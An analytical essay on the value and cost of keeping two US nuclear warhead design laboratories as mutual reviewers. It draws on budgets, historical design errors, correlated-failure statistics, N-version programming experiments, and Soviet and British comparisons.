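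Los Alamos and Livermore are not full peers of Sandia, so this mistake was not a failure of their rivalry. But the British reviewer who caught it was not a peer in the usual sense either. Someone who had spent a career on such systems might have missed it, as Sandia's own reviewers did.

Los Alamos and Livermore also needed an outsider's help with ageing plutonium. They disagreed about how much to worry, and both were designing experiments to find out. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel but never on weapons then suggested an approach that gave a better understanding of how ageing affects pits, and both laboratories adopted it. The rivalry had shown that the question was open, but neither laboratory had thought of the better method.

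Finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. The committee heard about an internal Sandia review of an igniter for a small rocket motor on the B61 bomb. The reviewers raised a concern, but their results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases, reviewers recommended changes and the Air Force or Navy declined to make them, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

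### Errors that both laboratories missed

Los Alamos made the most harmful known error in American nuclear testing when it underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because part of the fuel they had treated as nearly inert reacted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

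There is no well-known account of Livermore warning Los Alamos about its mistake with the fuel. It is unclear whether Livermore's scientists shared that mistake, but they were hardly in a position to correct it. Their laboratory was eighteen months old, and its own device in the same series of tests fell far short of its predicted yield.

Livermore's Polaris warhead, the W47, which its designers had changed during the pause in testing, had a different kind of fault, a mechanical safety device that could jam and leave the weapon a dud. In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded as intended, but by the mid-1960s checks on stored warheads had revealed the fault. According to a widely repeated estimate, about three-quarters of the later version were defective in 1966, and repairs took some time.

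In the usual public accounts, Los Alamos played no part in finding the defect. A careful rival might have questioned the safety device before production, but even a perfect simulation of the explosion would not have shown that a mechanism would stick after years in storage. The successful 1962 test did not show it either, so somebody had to inspect the actual weapons.

A nuclear test exposed a flaw in the W80, the Los Alamos cruise missile warhead that Livermore later took over. In January 1981 the warhead failed at very low temperature and produced only a fraction of its intended yield, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear*. Both laboratories then spent months on the repair and needed another test to prove it worked. Livermore evidently helped once the flaw was known, but the article gives no sign that the laboratory had predicted the failure.

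Livermore's weapons managers told Congress in 1987 that a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with a problem, and that in three-quarters of those cases scientists had discovered the problem only because testing continued. The managers had a reason to stress such cases because they were arguing against tighter limits on testing, and some of the problems came from ageing rather than design mistakes. Even so, many flaws must have got past both the designers and their rivals during the decades when the two laboratories competed hardest.

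In *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a report for the Navy, Marsh (1993) called the designers' record of predicting yields "remarkably good", even in the first test of a new design. But Livermore's managers said that designers gave their first versions generous margins, and that surprises came later, when they reduced those margins or tested the weapon in extreme conditions.

This was part of a larger argument in which the weapons laboratories were on the same side. For years they and the Energy Department maintained that nobody could stay confident in the stockpile without nuclear tests. Kidder, who worked at Livermore, challenged this claim. When members of Congress asked for his views in 1987, the laboratory made him available only if it could submit a second report. Marsh, who worked at Argonne, a laboratory that does not design warheads, agreed with Kidder that the country could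 keep its weapons reliable without testing.

The United States has maintained its nuclear stockpile without a test since 1992. That does not prove Kidder right, because only a test could show for certain that the warheads still work. But Los Alamos and Livermore both depended on testing for money and prestige, so neither had much reason to challenge the other's case for it.

### Missing energy and a missed prediction

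The laboratories may also know about a problem for decades without solving it. In the 1960s, data from nuclear tests suggested that some of the energy that scientists expected from an explosion was missing. This "energy balance" problem seemed to break a basic law of physics, so there was clearly an error somewhere. Competition between the two laboratories and several hundred more nuclear tests did not resolve it. In the early 2000s, according to Bartman, a team under the Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane began the experiments that helped to solve it.

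Hurricane's team did some of its experiments at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore that opened in 2009. Livermore built it partly to achieve ignition, in which a fusion reaction gives off more energy than the laser delivers to the target. The laboratory's simulations predicted ignition during a campaign that ended in September 2012, but it did not achieve ignition until 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

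The simulations had overestimated how well the fuel would hold together. A Livermore team led by Vladimir Smalyuk later studied experiments with disappointing results and concluded that instabilities in the collapsing target were the main cause. Scientists from Los Alamos were among Smalyuk's co-authors.

Los Alamos had been involved in the project for years. Cooley, Laffite and Wilson (2005), in *Study of manufacturing induced defects in beryllium capsules*, were examining possible flaws in targets for the laser four years before it opened. They were looking for trouble, which is what a good reviewer does, but they were also helping to make the project work. Other people at Los Alamos seem to have been more hostile. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told Washington Monthly that if he wanted to hear what was wrong with the laser, his best option was to ask at Los Alamos. (For the faults of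 a big Los Alamos X-ray machine, he would ask at Livermore.)

Gusterson's remark is good evidence that the rivals criticised each other's projects and were willing to do so to an outsider. It does not show that Los Alamos formally predicted the 2012 failure, or that its own simulations had produced less optimistic results. The experiment settled the question, much as a nuclear test would have. Livermore could try again quickly because the laser fires about 400 times a year.

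The missed prediction does not mean that Livermore's judgements of warheads are equally unreliable, because ignition in a laboratory was new, whereas the warheads in the stockpile are close to designs that worked when tested in Nevada. But it does show that skilled people can be wrong when they rely on simulations of conditions they have never tested.

### The committee's verdict

In 2015 the National Academies committee concluded that peer review at all three laboratories was mostly "healthy and robust". It found few examples of review leading to a major change of course, and the most important ones it listed were the work on plutonium's equation of state and on ageing. It also looked for problems that peer review had missed, and found no clear cases.

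The Sandia error looks like a failure of in-house review, since in-house reviewers examined the work and missed the mistake. The committee may have counted the episode as a success because a later reviewer found the mistake. But if a review fails only when no later reviewer ever finds the mistake, failures will be almost impossible to identify. Elsewhere, the committee did use its case studies to warn against relying too heavily on insiders.

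The bigger difficulty is that a missed error in a warhead can stay hidden. Suppose reviewers at one laboratory catch nine in ten serious errors and reviewers at another catch only five in ten. Without nuclear tests, neither laboratory would necessarily learn about the remaining errors, and both could truthfully tell a visiting committee that they knew of no failures. Before 1992, a test could reveal these errors, as one did with the W80.

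The laboratories also supplied the examples, and they had an interest in describing reviews that had worked, although Sandia, to its credit, described its own mistake. The committee could press them in classified meetings, but outsiders cannot see which cases it heard about and left out. Each laboratory was taking part in about 800 reviews a year, so the handful of published cases must have come from many thousands of reviews.

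The United States has never relied on a single design laboratory to maintain its stockpile without testing, so nobody can count how many more errors would have survived with only one. The committee's finding is compatible with a second laboratory that catches many serious errors, and with one that catches hardly any because there are few to catch.

The committee preferred a version of the second explanation. It thought the list of major corrections was short partly because the laboratories' teams were very good and usually got things right. It also argued that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems on its list. A test could show that a design had failed, but was much less useful for explaining why or for predicting how an old weapon would behave. This argument is fair for plutonium ageing but weaker for design errors like the one in the W80.

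Its most interesting reply was that a list of catches leaves out much of the benefit, because designers find many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review. They have to organize their reasoning and recalculate everything they plan to present, and may notice that a result does not look quite right. The committee thought expert designers were more likely than expert reviewers to spot a mistake, since most mistakes are subtle. The reviewers might then find nothing wrong, and no one would record a catch.

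It is plausible that designers find their own mistakes while preparing for a rival's review, as people do when preparing a talk. This effect is hard to check, because a review that found nothing can still be counted as a success. It also does not by itself justify a second laboratory, since any demanding audience might make designers go back over their work. A rival with its own codes probably has more of this effect than colleagues at the same laboratory, because the designers know that it can redo the calculation and get a different answer.

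## What does keeping two laboratories cost, and what makes them less independent?

Livermore received about $2.6 billion from the Energy Department in fiscal 2026, but closing its warhead design teams would save far less. Much of the money pays for a giant fusion laser, research unrelated to weapons, and warhead work that Los Alamos would otherwise have to do.

### The price of a second design laboratory

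The budget has no line for a second design capability, so outsiders can only estimate its cost. The table below groups the amounts Congress approved for the two laboratories in fiscal 2026, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

| | Livermore | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and refurbishing warheads | 286 | 509 |
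| Looking after existing warheads | 173 | 473 |
| Plutonium and other production work | 166 | 1,384 |
| Assessment science and engineering | 387 | 461 |
| Simulation and computing | 238 | 308 |
| Fusion research | 518 | 35 |
| Other weapons research | 65 | 88 |
| Buildings, security and information technology | 462 | 1,078 |
| Total for weapons | 2,295 | 4,336 |
| Energy Department work outside the weapons budget | 351 | 789 |

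Livermore spent about $625 million on assessment science, engineering and simulation, the areas closest to the ability to design and judge a nuclear explosive package. This was 3 per cent of that year's $20.4 billion for weapons. Adding the other weapons research and all of Livermore's spending on buildings, security and information technology brings the figure to about $1.15 billion, or just under 6 per cent. The larger figure probably overstates the cost of keeping that ability, because the buildings and guards also serve the fusion laser and the warhead programmes. But designers learn from the laser and from refurbishing warheads, so a review team without either might slowly lose its skill.

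The table leaves out work for other agencies, such as the Pentagon and the intelligence services. In 2013 such work made up 18 per cent of Livermore's budget and 9 per cent of Los Alamos's, according to the National Academies committee.

Staff are harder to divide up. Livermore has roughly 9,000 employees, but many of them work on lasers, biology, security or maintenance. NNSA does not fully know what scientific workforce it needs. GAO found in July 2026 that the agency had collected 20-year estimates from its sites but had not fully assessed them.

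Reviews can also save money. Sandia told the National Academies committee that its review teams had saved more than $1 billion by finding a way to reuse parts in the B61-12 bomb. But those reviews were internal, so the saving is not evidence that a second design laboratory pays for itself.

### Proposals to consolidate

In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, reviewed the Energy Department's laboratories. Galvin said that streamlining could save 30 to 50 per cent of their costs, according to a newspaper report quoted by Mello, the disarmament campaigner from New Mexico. He was referring to inefficient management, so the figure is not an estimate of what a merger would save.

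People at Livermore remember the task force mainly for proposing that the laboratory hand most of its weapons work to Los Alamos over several years. Livermore would still keep enough design skill to review Los Alamos's work until the government found another source of peer review. In September 1995, President Clinton decided to keep all three laboratories because he thought the country needed them to maintain its warheads without testing. He had just backed a complete test ban, so he also needed the laboratory directors to vouch for the stockpile.

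That gave the directors some political power. Mello accuses the laboratories of using their yearly letters on the stockpile to resist budget cuts, "essentially blackmailing the government for appropriations". He offers little proof, but directors do have an incentive to report doubts about a warhead, because they can then ask for money to resolve them.

An Energy Department task force under David Overskei took up consolidation again in 2005. It focused mostly on factories and wanted to concentrate production of nuclear parts at one site. It also recommended starting a new version of a planned replacement warhead every five years, which would have kept designers in practice. The National Academies committee later cited this as a precedent when it proposed a design competition every five years. Overskei served on that committee, so the two recommendations were not independent.

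In 2014, Mello proposed halving the two laboratories' combined budget over four years. In one version, Livermore would have lost 55 per cent of its weapons funding, leaving it roughly $450 million a year. It would have become mainly a peer review laboratory, responsible for one warhead or none. Adjusted for inflation, that $450 million is close to what Livermore now spends on assessment science, engineering and simulation.

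The National Academies committee wanted both laboratories to keep independent design capabilities, and judged that the benefits were "likely to outweigh" the extra cost. It gave no figure for either. Galvin's task force and Mello both accepted the need for peer review, so the disagreement is about how small the second laboratory can be. Scientists who only review other people's warheads may soon lose the ability to design one. Mello's strongest reply is that the work depends more on the quality of the staff than on their number.

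### A contest that went wrong

The Reliable Replacement Warhead began as a plan to replace old warheads with new ones that had wider margins and were easier to make, without resuming nuclear testing. Livermore and Sandia's California site competed against Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site over the design, and the contest soured relations between Livermore and Los Alamos in the mid-2000s.

According to the Arms Control Association, officials expected to name a winner in November 2006 but were still debating the designs that winter, and the press reported that a hybrid was the favourite. In March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design. The agency's acting head, Thomas D'Agostino, said the design had closer links to old test data, "and that was the gold standard" (*LLNL gets RRW*, Physics Today, 2007).

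The laboratories had swapped roles since the 1950s. Livermore, which had once taken more risks, won with the more conservative design, and NNSA praised the losing Los Alamos design as "highly innovative". Because officials could not test either design, they had good reason to choose the one closer to something that had worked. But competition therefore no longer rewarded bold ideas as it had when a test could prove them right.

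The worst damage came from the joint review meeting. The National Academies committee thought the teams had criticised each other in front of officials too early, before the scientists could answer each other's objections among themselves. A designer who admits a fault in front of the customer may lose the laboratory years of work, and a rival has an incentive to exaggerate small faults. The criticism improved both designs, but the mistrust continued after the programme ended.

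Congress cancelled the programme before the prototype stage, so nobody found out whether the winning design was practical to manufacture or whether officials had been right to prefer it. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, testified that this was not a true design competition because no prototype was built (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016).

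The committee recommended that NNSA write down the requirements, objectives and selection criteria before any work begins. It also recommended that scientists from the two laboratories then review each other's designs and have a chance to respond before anyone presents the results outside NNSA. The committee expected these changes to cost nothing. Senior staff at both laboratories also said they wanted real competitions with clear rules.

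If the laboratories criticize each other's designs in private, they might agree to play down a weakness that both designs share. A written record of each objection and reply, which NNSA could read afterwards, would make this harder. The committee's recommendation on competitions did not call for such a record.

The committee also wanted the laboratories to build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion, on the understanding that none would enter the stockpile. It imagined a few dozen staff working on each competition. Representative Jim Cooper was sceptical and asked at the hearing, "How do you make it real without it being real?" He also complained that the committee had ignored how other countries might react. Peercy acknowledged that some of the report's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions, although the committee was unanimous.

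### How the laboratories grow alike

By 2015 many staff and managers were moving from one laboratory to another, and the Energy Department was encouraging the two to share codes and methods of analysis. The National Academies committee noted that some observers feared for the laboratories' independence, and it advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels. A director can keep a former Los Alamos designer off a panel reviewing Los Alamos, for example, but choosing panel members carefully would not guard against a mistake in a code that both laboratories use.

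Cooperation also has benefits, as the work on plutonium's equation of state showed. But if the laboratories ever settle on a single equation, they will share any error in it, and comparing their results won't reveal it. Peercy told Congress in 2016 that the two laboratories' models gave different answers, and asked, "which one is right?" He was arguing for building prototypes, but the disagreement was also a sign that the laboratories were still independent to some degree.

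Critics sometimes also point to overlapping management, but this probably threatens the laboratories' independence less than a shared code does. Private companies took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007, and the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel were partners in both companies. Bechtel lost its role at Los Alamos in 2018, but the university kept a share. Common owners may impose similar procedures or move managers between sites. Before 2006, however, the university ran both laboratories on its own, including during the decades when they competed hardest.

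Experienced designers are retiring from both laboratories at the same time. In 2015 the committee warned that the laboratories would run out of people with hands-on experience "in the next decade or so", which is about now. Someone who was 25 at the time of the last test is 59 today. The committee's other chair, Jill Dahlburg, compared the problem to cooking, where a beginner with a written recipe will rarely do as well as one who has worked beside an experienced cook.

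Designers who took part in tests had seen confident predictions fail. Their successors at both laboratories have learned from simulations and the same records of old tests, so they may trust the same simulations where they should not. Experiments can help because a result may contradict both laboratories. Scheber (2025), in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure*, argues that the laboratories do too few. One veteran designer thought they needed about twelve hydrodynamic experiments a year, but they did four in fiscal 2013 and seven in 2014. The main Los Alamos facility did four in 2023. Scheber also wants the country to be able to build new warheads quickly, which is a further reason to ask for more experiments.

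### How new warheads are assigned

There is no public sign of a full design competition since the committee's report. Around the same time, Congress created a Stockpile Responsiveness Program to exercise every skill needed to take a weapon from first concept to deployment. In August 2025 Scheber wrote that nobody had carried out a complete exercise of this kind for decades, and that NNSA had done little more in its annual reports than acknowledge the law.

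Officials now seem to assign each new warhead to one laboratory well before anyone builds a prototype. In February 2020, reporters asked both directors who would design the W93, a submarine missile warhead that an engineer quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the country's first new warhead design in decades. Neither would say, though Thomas Mason of Los Alamos remarked that "There's always competition", according to ExchangeMonitor's *National Lab Directors Hint at Competition on W93 Sea-Based Warhead* (2020). The laboratories may have compared ideas on paper before Los Alamos got the job, but the 2026 budget gave Los Alamos $367 million for the W93 and Livermore $4 million, which could pay for some reviewing but not for developing a rival design.

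In early 2025 NNSA chose Livermore to design the W80-5, a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile, according to the laboratory's annual report, LLNL (2026). Livermore was a natural choice because it was already refurbishing the closely related W80-4.

The budget also shows that Los Alamos has a large financial stake in the W80-4, which it both reviews and makes parts for. In 2026 Los Alamos received $118 million for the project, almost as much as Livermore's $131 million. The 2027 request would give Los Alamos $107 million and Livermore only $68 million. Most of the Los Alamos scientists who review the design may not help make the parts, but their laboratory would still lose money if a serious criticism stopped the project.

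More competition may be coming. A law passed in 2025 provided $200 million for early studies of new weapons, and NNSA plans to move some concepts on to feasibility studies in fiscal 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*. The candidates include an air-delivered weapon, probably for attacking bunkers, and perhaps another submarine warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*. The 2027 request for this work would give Livermore $8.4 million and Los Alamos $10.3 million. That fairly even split could mean that the laboratories will compete, or that each will study a different weapon.

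### The same AI model at both laboratories

Los Alamos and Livermore have also begun to share AI systems. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. That November the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI and government data to speed up research. The weapons laboratories are linking their supercomputers under the programme, partly to improve warhead designs, according to NNSA's administrator in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026).

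The vehicle in the title is Aires Tide, which measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Its designers used a commercial AI model and two supercomputers, Venado and Livermore's El Capitan. On at least this project, the laboratories worked with the same AI tool. But Aires Tide is not a warhead, and there is no public evidence that either laboratory has relied on the model to judge a nuclear explosive package.

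If the laboratories share an AI model rather than a physics code, each can still run its own simulations and compare them with test data. But if both use the model to rewrite old codes, summarise test records or suggest which uncertainties matter, it could introduce the same mistake into two analyses that are supposed to be independent. INWAP would be especially vulnerable because its value depends on the reviewers using different tools.

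Williams stresses that AI can support human experts but never replace their judgement. Even under that sensible rule, experts at both laboratories could overlook the same thing if they start from the same model's draft. NNSA could have the reviewers use a different company's model than the designers use, or do the most important steps without AI. Either precaution would probably cost very little compared with the $625 million or more a year that the government spends on a second opinion.

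## When do two teams catch more errors than one?

Whether a second opinion on warheads is worth $625 million a year depends on how often the second laboratory catches errors the first missed. There is no public count of such errors. But statisticians and software engineers have studied the general problem and found that a second team can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how often both teams miss the same errors.

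### Skill and correlation

Suppose that each of two teams misses a given error with probability q. If their misses are independent, so that one team's miss tells you nothing about the other's, both will miss the error with probability q². Real teams tend to miss the same errors. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the teams always miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is then:

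q² + r·q(1 − q)

The second term is the covariance, the extra risk from shared mistakes. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the variance of one team's score is q(1 − q), and the covariance of the two teams' scores is r times that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a survey of research on duplicated software, gives a more general version for two programs that fail at different rates.

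If each team misses one error in five, q is 0.2:

| Correlation (r) | Calculation | Errors both teams miss | Share of the first team's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.08 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% | 0% |

The figures in the last column equal (1 − q)(1 − r). When r is 0.5, the second team can catch at most half of the errors the first misses, however skilled the two teams are. If both teams became ten times better and each missed only 2 per cent of errors, about 1 per cent of errors would still get past both. If their misses were independent, 0.04 per cent would.

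A second team's different way of thinking can make up for its lack of skill. Suppose the first team misses 20 per cent of errors and the second misses 60 per cent, independently of the first. Then 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of errors get past both teams. The result is the same for two teams that each miss 20 per cent, if the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

The formula treats an error as caught if either team notices it, but in a real review somebody also has to believe that team and act. It also leaves out false alarms, which a second team makes more common. If each team independently objects to 5 per cent of the sound parts of a design, almost 10 per cent of the sound parts will draw an objection. Nobody has published values of q or r for nuclear warheads.

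### Where shared mistakes come from

Two teams can miss the same errors without ever meeting. Suppose that one error in three is hard to see, and that each team misses 60 per cent of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. Each team then misses 20 per cent of all errors. If the teams work in complete isolation, they both miss the same 36 per cent of the hard errors, which is 12 per cent of all errors. The correlation between their misses is 0.5, entirely because some errors are harder to see than others.

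Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for software in 1985. Littlewood and colleagues explain that separately written programs would fail independently only if every input were equally difficult to handle, which is very unlikely. One way to reduce the correlation, r, is to make the teams use different methods, so that they find different things difficult. In theory this could even make r negative, with each team strongest where the other is weakest, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that about a real system.

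As is common in engineering, a nuclear reactor might have two different shutdown systems, one that responds to temperature and another that responds to pressure. *Design Diversity* (2001), by the same researchers, argues that such systems are a good way to improve reliability, but that their failures would probably still be positively correlated.

Two teams may also share things that raise r further. People with the same training tend to approach a problem in the same way. A faulty measurement in shared data or a bug in shared computer code can mislead both teams. If both assume that a certain kind of failure is impossible, neither will look for it. A shared funder can give both teams the same reason not to ask a question, as with the weapons laboratories' joint defence of nuclear testing.

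Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. Los Alamos and Livermore can write separate codes and hire from different universities, but they share the same records of old American tests.

### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known experiment on this subject comes from software engineering. In the 1970s engineers began to propose N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer accepts the majority's answer. Supporters expected the method to be very reliable if the programs failed independently, and many assumed that they would.

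Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. A program had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

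Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed in 1,255 of the million cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Students at the two universities made the same mistakes even though they were on opposite sides of the country. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also shared several faults with others.

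Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the task were harder than others. They also suggested, more worryingly, that ordinary testing removes people's individual slips and leaves the mistakes that many people make. If this is true of warheads, the errors still in the stockpile may be the ones a rival is least likely to notice, because these designs have already been through years of checking and, before 1992, nuclear tests.

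### The critics' reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They called the student participants' programming "casual" and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the trial began.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about 1990, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested 20 other programs for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

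The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor substitute for professionals building a large system, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that their result might not extend to other programs. But the critics had no data showing that professionals would share fewer mistakes. In 2005 Michael Lyu, another of the critics, and his colleagues Cai and Vouk still called the question "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

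Both sides sometimes lost sight of how useful the extra programs were. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Some groups of three were still less reliable than the best single programs. (The pattern also appeared when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI: there were far more shared failures than independence predicts, but voting in threes cut the average number of failures by two-thirds.)

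Two weapons laboratories cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. Engineers who run only two computer programs have the same problem, so they need a safe response for when the answers differ. Knight and Leveson described a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. There is no obvious equivalent for a warhead. If a weapon were withdrawn whenever the laboratories disagreed, an error by either one could take part of the arsenal out of service.

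It is also unclear whether money is better spent on adding a second team or on strengthening the first. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 for adding a second team, and said the advantage would grow as programmers improved. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues checked this against two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, more reliable programs gained more from being combined, but in the NASA experiment, combining programs helped less in conditions where the individual programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there was no general rule.

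Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used different software in the duplicated flight controls of its A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing's engineers thought separating the programmers would limit their conversations with the engineers who set the requirements, and those conversations were an important way to catch mistakes. The weapons laboratories faced a similar choice over plutonium's equation of state.

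### Useful duplication or false security?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about government agencies. Martin Landau's 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, challenged reformers' usual view that overlapping agencies are wasteful. It begins with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the aircraft's rudder malfunctioned but the pilot could land using the other controls. Landau thought governments needed spare capacity for the same reason, and he saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its federal and state governments, as an example.

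Landau took his mathematics from engineering, where each duplicate part greatly reduces the chance of total failure if the parts fail independently. The top row of the table above shows this case, which is the most favourable unless the two teams have opposite weaknesses.

In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor studied real overlap among public transport agencies in three American metropolitan areas. He took shared failures more seriously than Landau had, and showed that a duplicate can still help if the failures are only partly correlated. In Minneapolis and St Paul, two public bodies disagreed about how much to rely on buses, and each had a reason to look for weak points in the other's plans. The weapons laboratories have a similar relationship, but the transport planners argued largely in public, where politicians and passengers could join in.

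Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who had studied accidents with nuclear weapons, was much less optimistic. After the attacks of September 2001, officials rushed to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure. One of them might help the attackers. Each might also be less alert because others were on duty, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. Sagan had also warned in an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, that backups make a system more complicated and can hide its faults, since nobody may notice a broken part if a backup takes over from it.

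The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 illustrates several of these dangers. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the first seal on earlier flights, but having a second seal made it easier to decide to keep flying. On a January morning, cold weather stiffened both seals in one joint, and both failed.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted Sagan's warning but questioned the numbers behind it. In one of Sagan's calculations, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 per cent effective, three are slightly worse than two, and six are useless. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) showed that this collapse disappears if each extra guard instead reduces everyone's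 effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. He noted that no public data existed on how strong these effects are. A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008), supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about guards, but a simulation cannot provide the missing data.

Even on Sagan's harsher assumption, two guards are better than one. But his warning is more serious if the two also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each laboratory relies on the other to catch problems, and so misses 30 per cent of errors instead of 20. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, 19.5 per cent of errors will get past both, and the government will have paid for two laboratories to catch about as many errors as one careful laboratory would alone.

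Designers who expect a hostile review may instead check their own work harder. If each laboratory then misses only 10 per cent of errors, 5.5 per cent will get past both. The National Academies committee thought that preparing for review did make designers more careful, though it gave no measurements. Bunn similarly noted that guards may be more willing to stand and fight if they have enough colleagues to win.

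Whether duplication makes agencies work harder or less hard depends partly on what they want. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make. If they share the government's goals, each may leave the work to the others, and several agencies can achieve less than one. Duplication is more useful when their goals differ from the government's. The goals of Los Alamos and Livermore partly match the government's, since both want reliable warheads, but each also wants the work for itself. Their competition probably protects them from the idleness Sagan described, but it gives them no reason to question work that benefits both.

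### The Soviet Union's second institute

Like the United States, the Soviet Union set up a second weapons institute. The first had opened in 1946 in what is now the closed town of Sarov, and the second opened in 1955 at what is now Snezhinsk, about 1,000 kilometres further east in the Urals. Historians usually give several reasons for the second: a single institute was vulnerable to an American attack, the work was growing quickly, and officials thought competition would be good for the first institute. They may also have been thinking of Livermore, which had opened less than three years earlier.

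Many of the new institute's first scientists, including its scientific leader, Kirill Shchelkin, came from Sarov, so it had skilled people from the start. Livermore, by contrast, had started with novices, and its first two tests fizzled. The new institute had a successful thermonuclear design by 1957. But the scientists from Sarov had learned to design weapons at the laboratory they were now competing with, so they had probably brought many of its assumptions.

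It is hard to say whether Snezhinsk checked Sarov's work. Published histories mostly describe rival designs and the tests used to choose between them, and there is no well-known case in which one institute found a hidden fault in the other's warhead. Andrei Sakharov, then a leading designer at Sarov, described a case of duplication in his memoirs. In 1962 the two institutes planned to test very similar devices, and he thought that one of the tests was unnecessary and that its fallout would kill people. He appealed as far as Khrushchev but could not stop it. Each institute wanted its own result, and the ministry that ran both of them let the tests go ahead.

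Russia has kept both institutes since the last Soviet test in 1990. They now have the same reason as the American laboratories to review each other's warheads, but outsiders know even less about how they do it.

### Britain's borrowed reviewers

Britain has had only one warhead design establishment, at Aldermaston, since the early 1950s. It developed its first weapons without American help because Congress had cut off almost all nuclear cooperation in 1946. In its first hydrogen bomb trials, in the spring of 1957, Aldermaston's designs fell well short of the megaton they were meant to reach. Its scientists had no domestic rival to warn them, but they could test again, and they reached a megaton with a changed design in November.

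The 1958 agreement with the United States let British scientists compare designs with colleagues at Los Alamos and Livermore who had solved the same problems. Americans have reviewed British work ever since, and Britain tested its devices in Nevada from 1962 until 1991. The arrangement is much cheaper than a second British laboratory, and the American reviewers' careers and budgets don't depend on Aldermaston.

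American reviewers are not entirely independent of the British programme, however. Soon after the agreement, Britain deployed its own version of an American warhead, and outside experts believe that its present Trident warhead is closely related to the American W76. A reviewer who has trusted the W76 for years may be slow to doubt a similar British warhead. The two countries also share a lot of data and experimental work. And the Americans review only as long as their own government allows it, so Britain cannot order them to look harder.

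Britain's experience therefore shows only that a country with one laboratory can maintain warheads for decades if it has access to another country's two laboratories. France is a better example of relying on a single national organisation, but the errors it has missed are just as secret.

Three or four countries would be too few to settle the question even if their files were open. The United States and the Soviet Union had two laboratories each, but they also had far more money, warhead types and tests than the other countries, so nobody could tell whether the second laboratory or one of these other factors explained a difference in errors. Both countries also founded their second laboratories mainly for reasons other than catching errors. Since testing ended, some faults may never be discovered. These cases can show how rivalry works and goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate r.

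### What a useful rival needs

The theory and the cases together support five conditions under which a second team is likely to be worth having. The evidence for some is much better than for others.

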